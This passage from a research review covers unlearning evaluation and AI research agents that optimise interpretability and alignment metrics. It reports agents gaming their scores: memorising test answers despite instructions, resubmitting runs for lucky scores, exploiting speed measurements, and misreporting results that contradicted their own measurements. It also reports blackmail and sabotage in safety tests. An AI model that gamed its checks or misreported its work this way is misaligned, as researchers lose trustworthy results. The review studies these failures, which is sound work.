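At 50 steps, the slowed model is indistinguishable from the never-trained one, but by 500 steps it is clearly relearning faster. The collapsed model has the lowest scores throughout. A model can't have less knowledge of a subject than one never trained on it, so learning more slowly than the never-trained model suggests damage or an obstacle to training. Researchers should therefore aim to match the never-trained model's curve rather than get the lowest score.

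Researchers should also compare methods at similar forget and retain accuracy before retraining, and report the final accuracies as well as the gains. Otherwise a method can look robust because it forgot little, as DPO did, or because it destroyed the model. They should try several learning rates, since a method may resist relearning at only one of them. Lee and colleagues did this and reported the strongest recovery at each stage.

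O'Brien and colleagues released models trained with and without the biology filter, which makes it easier to obtain a reference model that was never trained on a given body of real knowledge. Researchers can now apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, retrain it and the filtered model on the filtered-out material, and compare how fast they learn it.

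## AI research agents that optimised interpretability metrics

In the studies described so far, people designed each method and then measured it. In 2026, several groups handed much of the design work to research agents, which are AI systems that propose, run and judge experiments with little human direction. These systems mostly repeat the same loop:

1. Propose a change to a method, based on the results so far.
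2. Write the code for it.
3. Run a fixed program that tests the new version and returns a score.
4. Record the result, build on the change if the score improved, and start again.

The loop needs a score that a program can calculate quickly, and many interpretability metrics qualify. For example, an agent with a single GPU can test about 70 ideas a day on SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark with known features. But the loop keeps anything that raises the score, including lucky runs and tricks that exploit a flaw in the test.

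### Claude on SynthSAEBench

Chanin (2026), in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in such a loop on SynthSAEBench. Claude worked in "sprints", each ending in a written report, and Chanin steered it lightly by editing a list of ideas. The best design in the benchmark's paper had an F1 score of 0.88 for detecting the true features. Claude raised this to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the score of linear probes trained on the true labels.

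The average cosine similarity between learned and true directions also rose, from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin estimated that an SAE of this size could reach only about 0.87 even with a perfect encoder, so Claude achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement.

Both scores compare the SAE with the true features, so they are much closer to the target than explained variance is. The SAEs almost certainly got better at recovering the features of this synthetic model, but it is still uncertain whether the same changes help on a language model.

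Five changes produced the improvement. Claude came up with two of them on its own by adapting ideas from published papers. Two were already options in Chanin's code, and Chanin had hinted at one of them. The fifth was Chanin's idea. Claude also tried many ideas that did not work.

The change that impressed Chanin most adapts LISTA, an algorithm from 2010. An ordinary SAE chooses its active latents in one step. Claude's version chooses latents, subtracts their reconstruction from the activation, and passes the remainder through the encoder again. It then adds 0.3 times the result to the original scores and chooses again.

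To see why this can help, suppose latents A and B have unit-length directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and the input contains only feature A. The first step gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.6, because their directions overlap. If the SAE activates both, its reconstruction contains an extra 0.6B, so the remainder is −0.6B. The correction lowers A's score to 0.89 and B's to 0.42. B's score falls by 30% and A's by only 11%, so B is now more likely to lose its place to a latent whose feature is in the input.

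When Claude and Chanin used more than three correction steps, or let the size of the correction be learned during training, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well. Chanin suspects that the extra steps let the SAE exploit correlations and accidental overlaps between features, as Matching Pursuit SAEs seem to do. A loop that scored SAEs by explained variance would probably have kept these changes.

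Chanin then tried the changes on language models, using SAEBench, and could not establish whether they helped. The LISTA encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best on synthetic data, and with smaller corrections any effect was hard to distinguish from noise. SAEBench's scores often conflicted for the same change, and testing a change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computing. Chanin still thinks one of the five changes, which sorts latents by how often they are active, is almost certainly an improvement, but has not shown this.

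Chanin also suspects that Claude "hill-climbed a bit too much on that specific model", since every experiment used the same synthetic model. The planned fix is a set of synthetic models with different properties. In the comments on the post, Chanin agreed with a critic that noise probably explains some of the gains, but argued that the method would be worthwhile even if only a tenth of its results were insightful.

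Another researcher had given the same task to a team of Claude agents two weeks earlier and reported an F1 score of 0.989. The agents' solution leaves training unchanged. When the SAE is used, the method checks whether removing each active latent would hurt the reconstruction and switches off the roughly one-third that contribute too little. It scores higher than the linear probes, perhaps because a linear probe detects each feature separately while this method takes the other active latents into account. The researcher had not tested it on SAEBench either.

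A loop can also discard a good idea by mistake. In one sprint, a bug kept the experiment from testing the idea, but Claude confidently reported that the idea had failed. It found the error only after Chanin suggested checking whether the code was running. A final score doesn't show such mistakes, because it reflects only the changes the agent kept. Claude also tended to keep building on the first things that worked, and Chanin had to push it to try something different.

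### A search over 2,500 probe designs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs, and gives the model the best programs so far as examples for the next round. Kramár and colleagues used it to improve probes on Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and tested about 2,500 designs. The score was a weighted average of errors on validation data, which left out jailbreaks and harmless long prompts.

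On separate test data, the search closed about half the gap between the original probe and the best performance the researchers thought possible. The table shows the original probe, a design from early in the search and one from the end. All figures are percentages, and the last three rows give the share of attacks each probe missed.

| Test | Original probe | Early design | Final design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
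| Weighted error on all test data | 3.53 | 2.87 | 2.53 |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 87.88 | 7.79 | 4.76 |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | 43.39 | 28.07 | 27.61 |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 2.40 | 42.28 | 11.28 |

The final design was much better at finding attacks in long prompts, but it missed nearly five times as many attacks that used known jailbreaks as the original probe did. The early design missed over 40% of these attacks. The search's score did not count jailbreaks, so it did not penalise designs for missing them. The researchers could see the problem only because they tested for it separately.

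Part of the apparent progress was luck. Probes of the same design perform differently depending on the random seed used in training, and some happened to do well on this weighting of errors. Kramár and colleagues believe the large early drop in validation error came from selecting such probes, and note that test results improved less than the validation curve suggests. They reduced the problem by training each design several times before scoring it.

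The remaining improvement seems real. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, chose the best by validation error and measured its test error. When they simulated repeating this selection, the AlphaEvolve design beat the original probe more than 96% of the time. It tied with the probe the researchers had designed by hand. AlphaEvolve had independently found a similar solution, which relies on the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

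The same team used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompts that generate jailbreaks for testing. In early runs, it sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a success. Counting it as a failure largely fixed the problem. Kramár and colleagues found such surprises common, and they recommend starting with a small search, finding out why other measurements lag behind the optimised one, and only then running a larger search.

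One of the Gemini researchers raised the same concern about noise in the discussion of Chanin's post, and pointed to a similar search in which Andrej Karpathy used an agent to improve language model training. The agent's last "improvement" was a change of random seed.

### Models that printed the answers

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent new kinds of statistical model for tabular data. Each model had to predict well and print a description of itself that a language model could use to work out its behaviour. The second requirement is similar to scoring explanations of neurons by simulation.

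A fitted model might print y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. In one test, a language model sees only this printed text and has to work out what the fitted model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. It should answer 5.97. In other tests, it has to identify which input matters most, or find an input that would produce a given output. The researchers wrote 200 tests, used 43 to guide the search and held out the other 157.

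A description could also pass by listing 5.97 as the answer to that question. The instructions prohibited writing out the answers without building a model, but some agents did it anyway. Several models did well on the 43 development tests and much worse on the held-out ones. Singh and colleagues read these models' descriptions and found that many listed answers to the development tests. Most came from runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, at its highest reasoning setting.

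After the researchers excluded the models with suspicious gaps between the two scores, the scores correlated at 0.65. This figure overstates their agreement, because removing the cases where two scores disagree most will nearly always raise their correlation. The held-out scores are better evidence. One new model passed 71% of the held-out tests and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, the most accurate existing model, which passed only 17%. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% but predicted much less accurately.

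The new models also helped with a task that the loop had not optimised. The researchers gave ten of them to four data-analysis agents and tested the agents on BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets unrelated to the unlearning method of the same name. A language model compared each analysis with one by human experts. Average scores rose by 73%, 47%, 32% and 8%, with the smallest gain for the strongest agent. To check whether the agents had improved just because they were given a recommendation, the researchers recommended existing packages instead. This changed scores by less than 4% for the agents they report on, though it accounted for about a third of the strongest agent's gain.

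The printed text does not always fully describe the model. Eight of the ten models had a separate strategy for what to print, and some printed a simple slope in place of the more complicated curve they used for predictions. This evidently helped agents analyse data, but it would be a drawback for anyone who wanted to know exactly how the model worked. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests may not measure how well people can understand the models.

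Telling an agent not to cheat did not work reliably in these runs. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports more success from telling agents that their work would also be scored on held-out data. In its experiments, agents wrote programs to analyse recordings of Quran recitation, and adding one paragraph about the held-out scoring stopped them from literally memorising answers. The best program made about a tenth as many errors on held-out recordings as the existing software and has since replaced it. Although outside interpretability, this is a clear example of an unattended loop producing something useful from a metric that agents had also tried to exploit.

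### A small gain that transferred

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test with known answers. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules, such as buying a car only if certain conditions hold. An interpretability agent sees ten of a model's decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, then has to predict the model's other decisions.

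Without any tool, the agent was right 75.0% of the time on models trained to give no explanation. Relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a decision, raised this to 79.7%. With SAEs, circuit tracing and the other tools that did not rely mainly on gradients, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the no-tool result. Barez and colleagues likewise report that current mechanistic tools have not clearly helped interpretability agents.

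The researchers then asked Claude Code to improve the interpretability agent, and it tested 78 variants in about 25.5 hours for about $600. During the search, it could use only models that decided whether to buy a car and had not learned to explain themselves. The researchers checked its improvements on other decisions and on models trained to give misleading explanations. The table shows percentages for the final agent and for relevance patching alone. Field F1 measures how well the agent identified which parts of the input the hidden rule used.

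| Models tested | Accuracy, relevance patching | Accuracy, final agent | Field F1, relevance patching | Field F1, final agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car purchases (used in the search) | 80.7 | 82.7 | 80.1 | 85.0 |
| Other decisions | 79.2 | 80.6 | 77.5 | 80.5 |
| Misleading explanations | 78.7 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 |

The final agent did better in every row, so the search had found more than tricks for car purchases. But the gains were smaller on data not used in the search, and most of the accuracy gains were within the margin of error. The improvements in Field F1 were more robust.

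Claude had mainly found better ways to use available information. It adopted the existing method of relevance patching, generated candidate rules with a program, and improved the instructions and formatting. It discarded more than 45 attempts, including some based on SAE latents and attention weights, and found no new source of information about the models. Zhong and colleagues conclude that larger gains may need substantially new methods.

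### Checking what interpretability agents report

Agents also do interpretability research directly, by running experiments on a model and explaining what its parts do. The obvious way to evaluate their explanations is to check whether they reproduce published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six published studies of circuits, groups of components that together perform a task. One circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

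Haklay and colleagues' agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time and made an average of 14 tool calls on each. Another language model judged whether its explanations matched the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, but it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one step. Designing its own experiments therefore did not improve the agent's overall score, although Haklay and colleagues saw it test its ideas sensibly on new sentences.

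The published findings were also an imperfect standard. One study described an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, as attending to the previous token. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the study.

Claude could also give some of the answers from memory. When the researchers asked about the circuit for the "Mary" task without letting it run any experiments, it listed the individual heads and their functions. The problem was easy to miss because during the evaluation Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the paper's terminology.

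Haklay and colleagues tested how much Claude relied on memory by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so Claude was making considerable use of the evidence. With less noise, accuracy barely changed, which could mean that Claude was recalling the answers or that it could still detect the pattern in the results.

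They also proposed a score that needs no published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts heads together if they are interchangeable and separates them otherwise. On a scale from −1 to 1, average scores on five tasks ranged from −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings, from −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's, and from 0.02 to 0.21 for the human experts'. The agent had found some real structure, but its average was below the experts' on every task.

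Haklay and colleagues suggest using this score to choose the best of several runs. The score tended to agree with the published groupings on four of the five tasks but had almost no relationship to them on the fifth, so anyone who selects runs by it would still need another check on the result.

*SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on a narrower skill. Each agent had to find the best latent for a concept, such as Portuguese text, among the 131,072 in an SAE. The agents could write texts and see which latents were active on them. The benchmark then compared each agent's choice with a latent chosen by experts, measuring how well the latent separated texts with the concept from similar texts without it, and whether adding its direction made the model write about the concept.

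The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on separating texts, close to the experts' 98.9. The best agent score on steering was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts. Part of the steering gap is due to the set-up, because the agents could measure when a latent was active but could not try steering with it before submitting. Some of the experts' latents also came from public collections intended for steering. The result still fits earlier evidence that a latent that detects a concept well may not steer well.

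The overall score can also be misleading. For Portuguese, one agent chose a latent that separated the test texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' choice. The agent's latent scored 64 overall, compared with 95 for the experts' latent, because a third of the score depends on how strongly the latent is active relative to others in the SAE. Relative strength may matter to someone who wants the model's main representation of Portuguese, but not to someone who only wants to detect Portuguese or steer with the latent.

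The agents often designed good experiments. While looking for a latent for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that was active on sentences about cats but even more active on "Copycat killer". It correctly concluded that the latent detected the letters "cat" and rejected it. But on the Portuguese task, the same agent submitted a latent even though its own test on matching sentences in several languages had shown an activation of 3.81 for Portuguese and 4.50 for English.

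Another agent, GLM-5.2, was looking for a latent that activates on descriptions of clinical symptoms. The latent it chose activated at 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, but the agent dismissed this as negligible in its report. Both agents had already made a measurement that contradicted their conclusion.

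## Whether automated research would repeat the pattern at scale

Human researchers already relied on weak proxy metrics, so automation would not create the problem. The worry is that agents could produce a much larger number of misleading results than people did before anyone noticed the flaw.

1. Researchers give agents cheap, automatic metrics to optimise.
2. Those metrics can improve when the target does not.
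3. The more candidates an agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits such a gap.
4. The checks that exposed the gaps came from outside the metric.
5. Agents will not speed up those checks as much as they speed up optimisation.
6. Therefore automated research will produce more misleading results before anyone exposes them.

The number of papers a flawed metric puts in doubt depends on how quickly somebody exposes the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that people publish 50 papers a year that rely on the metric, and somebody exposes the flaw after three years, about the time between the first linear probes and control tasks. That leaves 150 papers in doubt. Agents publishing 20 times as fast would leave 3,000 if exposing the flaw still took three years, but only 150 if they also exposed it 20 times sooner.

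### Cheap and expensive feedback

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to make small open models less prone to failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Training a model with each method took about 30 minutes on one GPU. An agent cost about $4 an hour in language model fees, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* cost about $22 an hour including model training, or $18,000 for 800 hours.

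Feedback can take more compute than this. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) points out that agents can write a candidate program quickly, but training a model with it can take anything from hours to decades of GPU time. Agents then propose far more candidates than they can run. Since most candidates never get a score, progress depends on choosing which ones to try, not just on keeping those that score best.

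This objection applies to training frontier models, but much less to the metrics used in interpretability and unlearning, where one test often takes minutes. *AI Research Preference Models* also proposes to solve the problem by having another model predict which candidates are worth the computing time. Those predictions are themselves a proxy metric that takes even less computation.

Slow feedback may instead affect which problems agents work on. Chen and colleagues expect that some serious failures will appear only when a model works on its own for days, and that automated research will progress more slowly on these. Agents would then make the most progress on problems that already have a quick metric.

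### How wide the gaps are

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers studying the safety of advanced AI cannot avoid proxies. They cannot safely give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm, so they must infer its behaviour from honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models. This shows that a gap between metric and target is possible, but not that it is large.

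Chen and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by combining benchmarks. For each one, they measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline score) / (best possible score − baseline score)

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% would score 40%, whereas its ordinary average would be 57%. If any benchmark failed to improve, the score was zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

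The agents' top-ranked methods beat the untrained models on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures studied. The methods chosen for further testing also did better in nearly all comparisons under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another in a multi-turn conversation. They kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that agents can improve more than the proxy metrics they optimise.

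The results were very different when the agents had only one benchmark. A team working on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three teams working on jailbreaks also improved on their own benchmarks, but their winning methods had almost no average effect on the benchmarks they had not seen. Similar agents therefore repeated the pattern or largely avoided it, depending on the metric people gave them.

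### How much luck a wide search adds

Suppose an agent tests N candidates that are all equally good. Each score equals the true quality plus a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The chance that one error exceeds x times s is less than e^(−x²/2). The largest of N errors should fall near the point that about one candidate would pass, so we can set

N × e^(−x²/2) = 1

which gives x = √(2 ln N). The best candidate therefore looks better than it is by roughly s√(2 ln N).

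This formula gives 2.1s for 10 candidates and 4.0s for 2,500, about the number of probe designs that AlphaEvolve tested. Both figures are somewhat high, because e^(−x²/2) overstates the chance of a large error. The true expected maxima are about 1.5s and 3.5s, so testing 250 times as many candidates slightly more than doubles the contribution of luck.

Real candidates differ in quality, so a wider search also finds better ones. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, half of the winner's advantage is real, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart. A wide search can therefore still be well worth running.

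A fresh test of the winner has new random errors, so on average it removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't remove the effect of a flaw that both tests share. The table again assumes equally good candidates and shows how far the winner's measured quality exceeds its true quality, in multiples of s. In the lower two rows, candidates also differ in how much they benefit from a flaw, with the same spread as the random errors.

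| Source of error | Test | Best of 10 | Best of 2,500 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Luck only | Original | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Luck only | Fresh | 0 | 0 |
| Luck and a shared flaw | Original | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Luck and a shared flaw | Fresh | 1.1 | 2.5 |

If the fresh test has the same flaw as the test used in the search, the winner of the wide search still looks 2.5s better on the fresh test than it is. Akhbari reports that in Anthropic's earlier experiment, some agents found shortcuts in the data, such as choosing the most frequent answer to a maths problem, and that these shortcuts also worked on the held-out data. Akhbari adds that spreading a search over many generations does not necessarily reduce the risk, because the risk depends on the total number of candidates tested.

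Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates their own best scores, since each was the highest of roughly 150. Luck alone could add about 2.6s to the highest score among that many equally good methods. This inflation is also one reason for caution about their comparison with 28 human researchers, in which the agents beat the humans' best ideas on all seven failures the humans worked on. The humans had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a score.

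For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from different positions on the agents' leaderboard. Lower scores are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audits came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Above that, benchmark scores kept rising, but audit results improved little or not at all. The agents may have been exploiting luck or gaps in the benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues point out that the small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. The audits covered too few methods, four per failure, to distinguish these explanations, but they do show that more optimisation had not made the models clearly worse.

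### Checks that people moved into the loop

Human researchers at Anthropic had already found a gap of this kind in their own safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data of this kind lowered it to about 1%.

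Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This achieved the same improvement on the test with about 1/28 as much data and did better in an audit, so only the audit distinguished the two models. They also warn that training on the test makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

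Once people think of an outside check, they can often add it to the automatic score. In their jailbreak experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark and 95.2% on another, while the accepted ones closed only 28.6% and 43.1%. Without this rule, the agents would have had a strong incentive to produce models that refuse nearly everything.

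When the researchers used Petri itself as the score, they added another rule that rejected models whose answers became too short or repetitive, because the auditor would find nothing harmful in nonsense. These rules weaken the claim that an automated loop must miss problems outside its original metric. But people still had to foresee each problem, and a search could find one they had missed.

A check also stops being an independent test once agents optimise against it. Chen and colleagues kept Petri out of the selection in their main experiments, so it could test those results independently. But twelve agents spent a week optimising Petri scores on each of two larger models, so researchers would need a new outside check for those models.

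### Whether agents will supply the checks

The hopeful view is that agents will also reduce the work of checking metrics. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI. Many of the checks that exposed weak metrics are routine once described. An agent can replace a network's weights with random numbers, shuffle the labels or retrain an unlearned model with very little human help. It also needs to score a null baseline only once for each metric, however many candidate methods it tests.

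Rerunning the best candidates would add little computation to a large search. After testing 2,500 candidates, an agent could rerun the top ten with ten new random seeds each, for a total of 100 runs, or 4% of the original number. If the noise comes from the seeds, averaging ten runs reduces its standard deviation from s to about 0.32s. Choosing the best of the ten averages then inflates the winning score by at most about 0.5s, compared with up to 3.5s in the original search.

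When reruns are easy, agents may instead use them to exploit noise in the score. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. One described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". These agents understood the noise well enough to measure it, but they were scored on their highest result, not their average. Such cases were rare, and none produced a method that the researchers reported.

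Scoring research agents on hidden data may encourage better habits. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites an agent's code. The agent sees only a public score while working on a task, but the system keeps a rewrite only if the agent's final solutions do better on hidden data. An agent therefore gains little by exploiting flaws that affect only the public score. Over eight days, the system produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

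The researchers then had three successive versions of the agent write faster programs for graphics processors. The agents could measure each program's speed in isolation, and the researchers checked how much of the speedup remained in a real training run. The original agent exploited the isolated measurement in 55% of 38 cases. The rate fell to 39% for a version from the middle of the process and 32% for the final one, although nobody had selected the agents for a lower rate. An agent that people had developed over two years exploited the measurement in 39% of cases.

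This is encouraging evidence that more optimisation need not mean more exploitation. But the test was small, and the final agent and the human-designed one differed by only three cases. Srikanth and colleagues also could not identify which changes caused the decline. One rewrite added a rule to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores. A reviewer reading the code might have counted this rule as a safeguard, but it never changed which solution the agent chose.

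The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring program that crashed on every test case whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the agent fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But the crash would normally have lowered the agent's score, so the agent had good reason to fix it. A harder test would be whether the agent finds and reports a fault that raises its score.

Agents also need to judge which checks are worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

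The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so TASTE cannot rank the models reliably. Human judgement was also an imperfect standard, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. The final benchmark left out the less clear-cut pairs. TASTE doesn't test whether a model would notice a missing null baseline. Its results give some reason to doubt that current models would choose the right checks unprompted, but they provide little evidence about whether the models could carry out checks that people specify.

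Using many agents as reviewers helps less if they overlook the same things. Suppose each of ten reviewers misses a given flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if one flaw in ten is of a kind that every agent misses, adding reviewers can't reduce the share of undetected flaws below 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make correlated mistakes because they share weights, data and training methods.

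There is some evidence that models share research preferences. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) compared models' choices of what to study next with those of human authors, and found that different models shared some of their disagreements with the authors. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, five agents started from five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks. Within about 20 methods, they were no more varied than agents that started from the same idea. The agents could see one another's results, which probably explains some of the convergence.

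People could review the agents' work, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers may have to work too quickly as the volume grows. If agents are trained to win human approval, the errors that remain may also be mainly those that people tend to miss. In a blind expert review, *IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI-written research proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A hurried reader who relied on presentation could therefore overrate the proposals.

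Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research contains undetected errors too. They expect the problem to get worse when agents start designing the metrics as well as optimising them, because a flaw in one metric would affect every study that used it. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, people still chose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping this division of labour, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find.
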